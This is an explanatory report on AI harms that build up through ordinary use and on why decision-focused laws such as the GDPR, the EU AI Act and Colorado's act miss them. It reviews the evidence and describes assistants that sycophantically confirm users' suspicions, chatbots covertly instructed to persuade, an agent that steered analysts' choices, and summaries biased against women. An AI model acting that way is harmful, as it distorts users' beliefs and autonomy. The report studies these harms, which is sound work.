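# Regulating AI harms that build up through ordinary use

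## What are diffuse AI harms, and what is a decision point?

A diffuse AI harm comes from many uses of an AI system, or spreads over many people, so that no single output or decision accounts for it. Possible examples include emotional dependence on a chatbot, skills that fade once software does the work, and beliefs that drift over months of conversation. Many AI laws instead cover cases where a system makes or influences a decision about someone and that decision is wrong or unfair. To address harm that builds up slowly, regulators may therefore have to borrow from the rules for consumer products, workplaces and medicines, which have dealt with it for much longer.

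Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applicants and refuses a loan to one whose score falls below its cut-off. The refusal has a date, an affected person and an organisation responsible for it. A law can require the bank to tell the applicant that it used software, to give reasons, or to have an employee review the decision. The refusal is a decision point, which is an identifiable moment when a system makes or shapes a decision about a person and to which a law attaches duties. A law is decision-centric if its main duties apply only where there is a decision point. These duties may fall on the provider, which develops or supplies the AI system, or on the deployer, which uses it in its own work, as the bank does here.

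Now suppose someone quarrels with a friend and asks an AI assistant whether the quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. The assistant acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading of events and breaks no content rule. The person returns the next week with another slight, and keeps returning for months. The assistant goes on endorsing the same account and, if it has a memory, tailors its reassurance to the explanations the person accepted before. A reviewer who read any one reply by itself would approve it, yet the person may find it harder and harder to imagine that the friend just had a bad day. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) offers this scenario as an illustration and does not claim that every assistant behaves this way. There is no decision point here because nobody has refused the person anything.

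A psychiatrist has since described a similar case. Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, reports on Hailey (a pseudonym), a woman in her mid-20s with an anxiety disorder and depression. Her boss introduced her to ChatGPT in 2024 for writing customer emails. Over the next two years she began asking it what a partner meant by a message, whether a new partner was losing interest, and how conflicts with friends and coworkers would end. She felt more confident in the moment, but gradually came to trust her own judgment less. Armstrong notes that one case cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, and Hailey had sought reassurance from other people long before she used a chatbot. Still, hardly any of the exchanges in the report would look alarming on their own.

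### Exposure, dose and latency

Most of the vocabulary for this kind of harm comes from toxicology and occupational medicine. Chronic exposure is repeated contact with a possible hazard over a long time, as opposed to one acute event. The *Glossary* of ATSDR, the US agency that studies toxic substances, sets the threshold at 365 days. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, uses a definition under which repeated exposure becomes long-term after 30 days, and notes that organisations differ considerably. Hailey's two years count as chronic under both definitions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed people for three weeks, which is long for an experiment with chatbots but too short to count as chronic under either definition.

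Dose is the amount of exposure, counting both intensity and duration. For a contaminant in drinking water, toxicologists express it in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. For a chatbot, the obvious measures are hours or messages, but they may be poor ones. Hailey used ChatGPT to break up long texts, at first mostly to save time, and she also used it to ask whether she and her ex-boyfriend would get back together. These are hardly the same exposure, even if she spends an hour on each. Zaboski, Sugino and King, three researchers at Yale's psychiatry department, therefore argue in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (2026) that clinicians should record what a patient uses AI for and keep hours of use out of the severity score. They add that it would count against their view if frequency of use predicted patients' outcomes better than purpose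 did.

Latency is the delay between the start of exposure and the appearance of harm. For cancers from workplace chemicals, it can reach 40 years, according to OSHAcademy, a safety training provider. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, so its earliest users have had only about four years of exposure. If chatbots cause a harm that takes a decade to appear, nobody could have seen it yet. Such a harm may not exist, but a clean record so far would not rule it out.

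### Three routes to diffuse harm

The person asking about friends is an example of harm building up in one user. Reassurance relieves anxiety for a while, but in anxiety disorders it tends to keep the anxiety going, because the person never learns that they can bear the doubt. Other people usually limit this. A sister who hears the same question for the tenth time gets tired of it or objects. A chatbot will keep answering in new words until the answer fits the worry. Zaboski and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing, but Armstrong saw the same lack of a stopping point in Hailey.

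Skills may erode in a similar way, though a loss of confidence can be mistaken for a loss of skill. Hailey, who had once been proud of writing essays in a few hours, told her therapist that she now stared at the screen and could not produce a sentence. When asked whether she had lost competence or confidence, she thought about it and said confidence. The difference would matter to a regulator because a person who has lost confidence may recover quickly once the tool is gone.

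Harm that builds up in individual users can still become a public problem, because even a rare reaction affects many people when a product has tens of millions of users. AI companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have attracted that many, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some users have developed strong emotional dependence.

Harm can also build up from effects too small to matter to any one person. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports that a chatbot which covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy moved them by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. If a popular assistant leaned one way on that policy, with the same strength, in conversations with ten million people, about 100,000 of them would give a different answer to a yes-or-no question, and none could show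 that the assistant was the reason. This estimate is probably too high. The chatbot in the experiment was instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant, and it opposed whatever each person already believed, so it did not push everyone the same way. Kalla takes the small effect as a sign that earlier experiments overstated the danger.

Small effects that reach everybody are also hard to find. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) gave the example of soft drinking water, which researchers suspected of contributing to heart disease. Everyone in Scotland drank soft water, so Rose called it futile to compare sick Scots with healthy ones. The possible effect became visible only when researchers included regions with harder water. If most people come to use largely the same few AI assistants, comparisons among users will have the same problem.

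This difficulty also arises in law, because a person who has lost very little has no incentive to sue. The legal scholar Smuha calls this the threshold problem in *Beyond the individual* (2021). *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), makes a related point about companies. Design features that are each minor and lawful add up across millions of users, and there may be no breach for an authority to act on.

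The remaining route to harm is through the material people later use to make decisions. Social workers in England increasingly use language models to reduce paperwork, for example by summarising case notes. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman had models summarise the same real notes twice, changing only the person's gender. Google's Gemma model played down women's health needs. Where it wrote that a man "is disabled", it wrote that a woman "has health needs". Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A social worker who uses such a summary to decide how much care to offer could offer a woman less, because access to care depends on perceived need, as LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* explains. It is unclear which models councils use, so the study shows a risk of harm but not that anyone has been harmed.

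In the care example, a human makes the decision, and the AI system contributes earlier by writing a summary that looks reasonable. Someone would have to compare thousands of pairs of summaries to notice anything wrong, and Rickman generated 29,616 pairs. Whether a law covers the summary depends on how far back from the decision its duties extend. This kind of influence need not involve an official. Kommerskollegium worries about language models that present contested or uncertain knowledge as settled to very many readers at once, who then make up their own minds.

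Whether a harm is diffuse depends on how it arises, which is separate from who bears it. Smuha sorts AI harms by whether they damage the interests of an individual, a group or society. Harm to a group is the sum of what its members suffer, while harm to society damages interests everyone shares, such as living under fair elections or equal treatment. A diffuse harm can be any of these. Hailey's would be an individual harm, if ChatGPT caused it. Biased care summaries would hurt women as a group, and arguably everyone who wants public services to treat people equally. Diffuse harms overlap most with societal harms, which Smuha says usually come from widespread or repeated practice and tend to show only in the longer term.

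### Trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues define trajectory neglect as the underestimation of harms that depend on a history of use, when safety work gives priority to vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. A trajectory includes the exchanges, their timing and context, the system's adaptations, and any changes in the user. A related idea appeared earlier in debates about human extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasted a decisive catastrophe, which is a single overwhelming event, with an accumulative one, in which smaller social harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. Li and colleagues apply the accumulative type to everyday chatbot use, where the outcome may be far less severe than extinction.

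The first reason they give for the neglect is that these harms are hard to see. If a chatbot gives out a dangerous instruction, anyone can copy the text and inspect it, but a gradual loss of confidence, or of willingness to hear another side, leaves no comparable record. These harms are also hard to attribute, because people bring their own troubles to a conversation. If a user becomes more isolated while talking to an assistant, the timing alone doesn't show whether the assistant contributed to the isolation, the user turned to it out of loneliness, or both.

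Trajectories are also harder to measure than outputs. A test of outputs has a target behaviour and a scoring procedure that others can repeat. To study a trajectory, researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point, a length of follow-up and a size of change that counts, and reasonable people will choose differently. An average may hide a small group who come to real harm, but searching through enough subgroups for one that looks bad will produce false findings.

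A developer who finds no unacceptable replies in a sample has evidence about individual replies, but cannot conclude that the product is safe for sustained use. Longer test conversations do not fix this if graders look only at the final answer. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, holds that single-session tests measure immediate quality well but are poor at detecting delayed consequences. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes emotional harms caused by one response from those that require many turns or long exposure, and concludes that content moderation is not enough.

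The rule about inference seems right, and it would hold even if the harms turned out to be small. But the definition also says that safety work *underestimates* these harms. To show that, someone would have to measure the harms and compare them with the attention they now get, which Li and colleagues do not attempt.

Repeated use is not in itself harmful. Repetition is how people learn, and advice is supposed to change what people think or do. Someone who works through statistics problems with an assistant every evening for a year has used AI heavily and probably knows more statistics. Studies of AI companions have reported that users feel less lonely for a while after a conversation. Long use is therefore at most a reason to investigate, and an assessment has to say which outcome it counts as adverse and then examine whether AI use is related to it.

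### Three candidate instruments

Lawmakers could respond in at least three ways. Post-market surveillance means collecting evidence of harm from many sources after a product is on sale, under a regulator's supervision. A usage-pattern duty is a legal duty triggered by how someone uses a product over time, such as long sessions or signs of dependence. A provider monitoring duty requires the company offering an AI system to measure its effects across users and report or act on the results.

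In Hailey's case, under post-market surveillance, her psychiatrist might file a report, which a regulator would pool with reports from users, researchers and companies. One report would not be enough for the regulator to act. It would need a signal, meaning a pattern suggesting that a product may cause a harm, and would still have to test it. A usage-pattern duty would rely on the company's record of her conversations. It would apply while she was still asking about her ex-boyfriend, whether or not anyone had proved that such questions do harm. Under a provider monitoring duty, the company would study its users as a population and would have to tell a regulator or change the product if the results were bad.

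Each arrangement gives different people access to the evidence. Doctors see patients but don't know how many people use a product without trouble. The company has that number, which is needed to turn a count of harms into a rate, but it has an obvious interest in a reassuring answer. Smuha proposed a public body to gather such information independently, modelled on the European Environment Agency. Detecting patterns in one person's use may mean processing the most private things that person has written, and Li and colleagues warn against using safety to justify unlimited surveillance. They also doubt that limits on conversation length would do much alone. Hailey turned to ChatGPT several times a day during a breakup and went days without it at calmer times, so a rule about long sessions might never have applied to her.

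## Why do laws built around decisions miss these harms?

Laws built around decisions miss cases like Hailey's because nobody made a decision about her, and they can miss biased care summaries because the AI system produces them before the decision. The EU's data protection law, its AI Act and a Colorado act that takes effect in January 2027 differ in what triggers their duties and in how much of the process leading up to a decision those duties cover.

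### What triggers the European laws

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. The standard example is an online lender whose software rejects an application with no employee involved. If a loan officer reads the software's score and weighs it against other information, the article does not apply.

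Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might avoid it by having a person make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives it draws strongly on it. In such cases, the decision happens at the agency, before the bank acts. But the article still requires an output about a particular person and a significant effect on that person.

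California will use a similar trigger in rules that start on 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They do not apply to a company if a human reviewer understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

The EU's AI Act generally treats a system as high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, public benefits, policing or asylum claims. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties apply before any decision is made, so the Act depends less on decisions than the GDPR does. But most of the listed uses involve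 an institution deciding something about a person, and the list does not include assistants for everyday advice.

Article 6(3) then ties the classification back to decisions. A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already completed, flag departures from earlier decision patterns, or carry out a task preparatory to an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies and must document its reasoning.

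The words "preparatory task" matter most for diffuse harm. If English councils came under the Act, a provider could argue that summarising a woman's care notes merely prepares for the social worker's assessment. Her lawyer could answer that a summary that understates her needs influences the outcome, and Rickman's paired summaries would be good evidence for that. The article's text does not settle the argument.

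No one will be able to test it soon either, because the EU's omnibus law of 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's rules on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) also cover only high-risk systems.

### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the US in 2024. It required developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and deployers also had to run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments. Businesses objected to the burden, and the governor signed the act with reservations. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a presidential executive order of December 2025 singled the act out as excessive, and in 2026 the Justice Department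 backed a lawsuit against it brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in May 2026, before it had taken effect.

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, lists what the state gave up: the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. EPIC regards these as important protections. The old act was decision-centric too. It dealt with AI used in important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care, so it would not have helped Hailey.

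The repeal still matters for diffuse harm because an impact assessment examines a system across the people it affects. It could in principle reveal that a hiring tool marks down one group by a point or two each time, whereas a notice tells an applicant only about their own rejection. Colorado dropped the duties best suited to finding discrimination spread thinly over many people and kept the ones that help a person who already knows something went wrong.

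The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), defines a "consequential decision" as one about a person's access to, or terms in, one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. The law's duties apply to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A deployer must post a notice that it uses the technology. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it. That person can then have inaccurate data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision where this is commercially reasonable.

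Colorado's attorney general had to decide by rule how much influence on a decision is enough. In August, the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards. One would have counted any factor with more than a trifling effect. The other would have let a deployer argue that an output was minor because independent factors played a significantly larger role. The October draft adopted the second, narrower standard. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed that choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

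The rules Colorado adopted on 19 November are nevertheless fairly demanding about human involvement. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, describes an example from the rules. A hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. Because the manager saw the score, the state presumes that it influenced the decision. The employer can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of the manager's own review, but cannot if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list. The rules thus cover many decisions that people make with software's help, which Article 22 would often not cover.

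The act excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. It also excludes chatbots that answer consumers' questions, provided that nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and an acceptable-use policy forbids such use. Search, product recommendations and content moderation do not count as consequential decisions, and classroom personalisation generally doesn't either. A pupil could use an AI tutor every school day for ten years without the act applying, unless the tutor's output affected something like admission to a course. If AI use erodes skills or shifts beliefs, it could well do so through these excluded products. Legislators had an obvious reason to leave them out, however, because including them would have extended the act to a large share of all consumer software.

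The act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. A court order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), bars the attorney general from enforcing the old act or its replacement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

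### Three cases

The table applies the three laws to a tool that scores job applicants, a general assistant that a recruiter asks to write the selection criteria, and an assistant that gives someone personal advice for months.

| Case | GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool scores applicants | Applies if no human really decides, or if the employer draws strongly on the score | Applies, because recruitment is on the list and profiling rules out the exemption | Applies by presumption once the decision-maker sees the score; the employer can rebut |
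| Assistant writes the recruiter's criteria | Does not apply if a recruiter assesses the applicants | Unclear: depends on intended use and the exemption for preparatory tasks | Probably does not apply, because the criteria are not about any individual |
| Months of personal advice | Does not apply, because there is no decision | Does not apply, because the use is not on the list | Does not apply, because there is no consequential decision |

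These laws were written for scoring tools. After the August draft, Fisher Phillips told employers in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) to expect any tool that ranks or scores people to be covered.

Hiring criteria are harder for these laws to cover. Suppose an assistant suggests that a good candidate has no gaps in employment, and the recruiter agrees. The suggestion isn't about any particular applicant, and the assistant may never see a résumé, but everyone with a gap is now at a slight disadvantage. If thousands of recruiters ask the same assistant for criteria and get similar answers, people who took time off to raise children or recover from an illness could face that disadvantage with many employers at once and have no score to challenge.

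Whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act depends partly on what use was intended, and by whom. A general assistant is not high-risk merely because a recruiter could use it. But if a company changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, Article 25 treats that company as the provider, with a provider's duties. This might apply to an employer that built its hiring process around a general chatbot, though the employer would then argue that drafting criteria is only preparatory.

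### How recruiters use generative AI

Some recruiters already work as the middle row describes. Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 people who hire staff in the US and had used generative AI in hiring (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026). They found 19 of them by writing to 560 people on LinkedIn, and the other three through acquaintances and referrals. In interviews of about an hour, they asked participants to reconstruct their most recent hire, then coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

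The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they made the decisions. One director of recruitment said that his team did not use AI for any real decisions. He also said that Google's Gemini transcribed the team's conversation with the hiring manager about a job, then produced the interview questions and scoring rubrics, which needed little further work. One rubric contained an item that should not have been there. Nobody noticed it because it was seventh on the list, and the team ranked candidates inappropriately. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" of hiring for this reason.

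A candidate who lost out because of item seven of the rubric would struggle to use a law built around decisions, since humans conducted the interviews and made the choice. Even if the candidate got a human review, the reviewer might well apply the same rubric and reach the same result.

Existing laws fit other examples from the interviews better than the recruiters realised. One recruiter let an AI agent screen applicants and said she could "almost blindly" pass on the 15% it approved. Another did not double-check whom her filter removed. Both described themselves as in control, but software was selecting applicants. Colorado's presumption would probably apply if the recruiters saw the tool's classification of each applicant, and in the EU Article 22 might apply to applicants nobody looked at. Enforcement could therefore correct one problem the study describes, that some recruiters treat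 automated selection as mere assistance, but the laws barely cover the other, that some let AI set the criteria by which they judge people.

The interviews also suggest that human review can become less effective over time. A recruiter with a year's experience was trying to depend less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. Another said she would know far more about the technologies she hired for if she took a training course, and compared asking AI-written screening questions to reading from a prompter. Colorado requires a reviewer who has had training and does not default to the system's output. If recruiters gradually lose the ability to assess candidates unaided, an employer could still appoint a reviewer with the right title, but the review would be less effective.

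The study cannot establish how common any of this is. It included only people who already used generative AI and relied on their memories, and three participants withheld details because of company policy. It did not compare hiring with and without AI-written criteria, so it does not show whether applicants fared worse. Some may have fared better. One chief executive had not wanted to hire an applicant whom a member of her team already knew, but reconsidered when ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who also did very well on take-home assessments. Surati and colleagues leave open whether AI's influence on the hiring process is a problem.

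### Do other laws fill the gap?

The gap is only partial, because some law does apply to slow harm. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain practices whether or not a system is high-risk. Two of its bans could cover chatbots.

The ban on manipulation covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Nobody has to prove that the company wanted to distort behaviour if its system had that effect. But the ban still requires a decision, this time by the user. Hailey's trouble was mostly a habit of asking, and an assistant that patiently answers an anxious question is not obviously using a manipulative technique.

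The ban on exploiting vulnerability comes closer to covering these harms because it requires only a material distortion of behaviour that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, not a manipulative technique or a particular decision. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, also mention harms that accumulate over time. However, the vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A severe anxiety disorder might qualify as a disability, but ordinary loneliness or heartbreak probably would not. The system must also exploit the vulnerability, so the ban would apply much more plausibly to a companion app that used guilt to keep isolated pensioners talking than to a general assistant that answers everyone in the same agreeable way.

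Both bans require significant harm, so they are poorly suited to effects that are tiny for each person. Harm to a group can count, so a regulator could try to add up many small losses, but Article 5 does not specify whether that is allowed. Separate rules on companion chatbots and general-purpose models cover some of the harms the bans miss. For example, Colorado passed a second act in 2026 that includes safeguards for teenagers against simulated emotional dependence, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

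The UK has no AI act, so a person harmed by an assistant has to rely on general law. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and the law firm AWO tested how well that works using four invented scenarios. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) summarises their analysis. In one scenario, a wellbeing assistant fails to notice that a user's mental health is getting worse. In the others, a personal assistant makes poor purchases and investments, a legal assistant gives wrong advice on housing or benefits claims, and a companion gradually moves a user towards more intolerant political views. The Institute and AWO found it difficult to identify an effective route to redress in any of the four.

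These laws miss such harms partly because stronger protections apply only above a threshold. An assistant counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so one sold as emotional support will probably escape the rules for medical devices. Users also have trouble getting evidence. UK data protection law entitles them to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an account of how the assistant behaved in their case. They may also have to show that the developer fell below a standard of care that nobody has clearly defined for this technology. UK law also offers no clear recourse for emotional harm or for a shift in someone's opinions.

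These are a research institute's scenarios, and a court might be more generous to a real claimant. They also show that the slow build-up of harm is only part of the problem. Someone who loses money on a bad investment or misses out on a benefit has a fairly definite loss, perhaps on a known date, but was also poorly protected in the analysis. Better access to evidence and a clearer standard of care would help these people and users like Hailey. The companion scenario would still be difficult, because the user may be content with the new opinions and see nothing to complain about.

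### The case for decision-centric law

There are good reasons to build a law around decisions. A refused loan applicant knows what she has lost and has a record of it, and the obvious remedy is for the bank to consider her again. Hailey, by contrast, would have to prove that ChatGPT changed her. Even if she succeeded, it is not clear what a court should order, because nobody can reconsider two years of advice.

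Practical rules, such as how long to keep records, also depend on the decision. Colorado requires deployers to keep records for at least three years from the date of a consequential decision. Without a decision, lawmakers would have to choose another starting point, and might end up requiring companies to keep intimate conversations indefinitely.

Tying a law to decisions also limits the cost of compliance, because a company can list its employment or lending decisions and check which tools feed into them. Even this fairly clear trigger has caused disputes. Crenshaw objected that the October draft confused correlation with causation, because it would presume influence when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as the software. He also complained that the state had not published an estimate of compliance costs. The point about causation is fair, although the Chamber's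 objections are predictable because it represents the businesses that would pay. The causation problem would be greater for a duty triggered by influence on a user's beliefs or confidence, because many other things affect them.

AI laws in the US can also face free speech objections. xAI's lawsuit claimed that parts of Colorado's 2024 act violated the First Amendment, even though the act concerned discrimination in areas such as jobs and housing. A law about what a chatbot may tell its users over several months would probably face that objection more directly.

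Colorado's new act, though, gives the claimant less than this defence suggests. She cannot sue under it, although she keeps her rights under discrimination, consumer protection and product liability law. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

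The case for building laws around decisions is strongest for individual rights, because notice, reasons and reconsideration make little sense unless someone has decided something. It is weaker as an argument against duties to examine a system as a whole, which need no individual claimant. Colorado's 2024 act contained such duties, and the AI Act's high-risk rules still do, but neither extended them to everyday advice. To do that, a legislature would have to name the harm companies should look for and have some reason to think that ordinary use causes it.

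## How good is the evidence that ordinary use causes cumulative harm?

The evidence is strongest for emotional attachment, which rose over four weeks in a large randomised trial. However, the people who talked to friendlier chatbots ended up no lonelier or more depressed than the others. Evidence that chatbots distort beliefs or bring on psychosis comes mostly from transcripts and case reports, which cannot show how the same people would have fared without a chatbot. For political opinions, an eight-week experiment suggests that small exposures have little cumulative effect.

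Cumulative harm means that using AI leaves people worse off, and that more use makes them worse off still. The best test would randomly assign people to different amounts of use and follow them for a long time. The main trials so far have randomised the kind of chatbot or conversation, but not the amount of use.

### Beliefs and autonomy

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. They had AI models rate each conversation and summarise the patterns, so that nobody had to read users' chats. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, adopt the assistant's moral judgments, or act in ways that did not reflect their own values. The ratings ran from none to severe. For false beliefs, a severe case would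 be an assistant confirming a user's belief that the government is plotting against him.

Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When moderate cases were included, the rate varied widely by topic. It was about 8% in conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% in those on health or on society and culture, but below 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of all use. The assistant confirmed users' suspicions more often than it invented falsehoods, which it seldom did. For example, a user might say she suspected her colleagues of spying on her, then return with a larger suspicion after the assistant agreed. Most of the patterns involving distorted beliefs escalated in this way within a conversation.

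The study measures the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the user. Suppose a man asks Claude to write a message ending his relationship and sends it unchanged. He may have already decided to leave and only saved himself some unpleasant writing, or he may have had doubts he never typed and gone ahead because the message was ready to send. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential for harm to a doctor's. A doctor knows more than the patient and controls the prescriptions, so could override the patient's wishes, though most doctors do not.

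They also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message ("it wasn't me") or acting on a false belief. They found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or misguided actions in 0.018%. They regard these as lower bounds, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. But an AI model inferred these signs from what users typed, and a user may have held the false belief before opening the chat. The study also treats each conversation separately, so it could not have followed someone like Hailey and provides little evidence about slow harm.

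Suppose, as Sharma and colleagues do for illustration, that a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs. This figure counts conversations with the potential for harm rather than people harmed, and one person may have many such conversations. It is also sensitive to small errors. If the AI rater wrongly marked 3 in every 10,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 30,000 of the 76,000 would be false alarms. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but a one-level difference could still mean rating a case severe that a person would call moderate. The true count could also be higher, because the first filter missed about a tenth of the conversations that mattered.

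To look for a trend, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, particularly from about June 2025, but they could not say why. People may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. Users may also have sent in fewer ratings about basic mistakes as the models made fewer of them, making personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

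Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They did so even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it. A company that judged its assistant by user ratings could miss these false beliefs. But some people may like being told what to do, and a high rating does not show that they were wrong to ask.

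### Persuasion

Kalla, Velez and Nikolovski ran an eight-week experiment on covert persuasion with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued covertly, and only when a particular economic policy came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and by 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, and by 21 percentage points on the same question.

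This counts against assuming that small exposures add up to a large effect. The main weakness is that users' exposure depended on what they asked about. Someone who mostly asked about recipes would have seen very few arguments about economic policy. The experiment is therefore a good guide to the effect of covert persuasion on one topic in ordinary use, but a poorer guide to its effect on someone who discussed politics with a chatbot every night.

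Persuasion also fades. In experiments on British political issues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. This limits how far repeated conversations can shift someone's views. If a monthly conversation moved a person by 10 points and 40% of any shift lasted to the next month, the total shift would be 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third. It would never pass 17. Real opinions may not fade at a constant rate, but the effects of repeated exposure can build up only when new effects are added faster than old ones fade.

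A single conversation with AI can change what people believe. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in experiments with 6,923 people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, though a later correction reversed the increase. Both papers tested brief exposure to AI that had been instructed to persuade. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that nothing comparable has shown up outside studies.

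People may be easier to influence when they have no opinion yet. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 data analysts to study a policy with the help of an AI agent and recommend whether to extend or end it. At several points the analysts chose between two equally defensible methods, and each time the agent favoured one picked by a coin flip. The analysts chose the agent's method 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

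That experiment harmed nobody, since either method was reasonable, and it involved one task with no repeated exposure. But one agent's preferences could skew a whole body of research if many analysts used it, even only once each, as with recruiters who take their criteria from the same assistant.

### Dependence and loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with 981 people, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers told participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

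On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end and spent a little less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so something else, such as the holidays, could have caused either change. Those who talked to ChatGPT the longest ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than the rest, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is the trial's most worrying result, but participants chose how long to talk and were not randomly assigned a duration. Their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to 28.

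The randomised comparisons are less alarming and harder to interpret. People assigned to personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent on the chatbot. At average levels of use, people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text, but this advantage faded among people who talked longer. These results give regulators little support for assuming that a warm voice and intimate subjects are the dangerous features.

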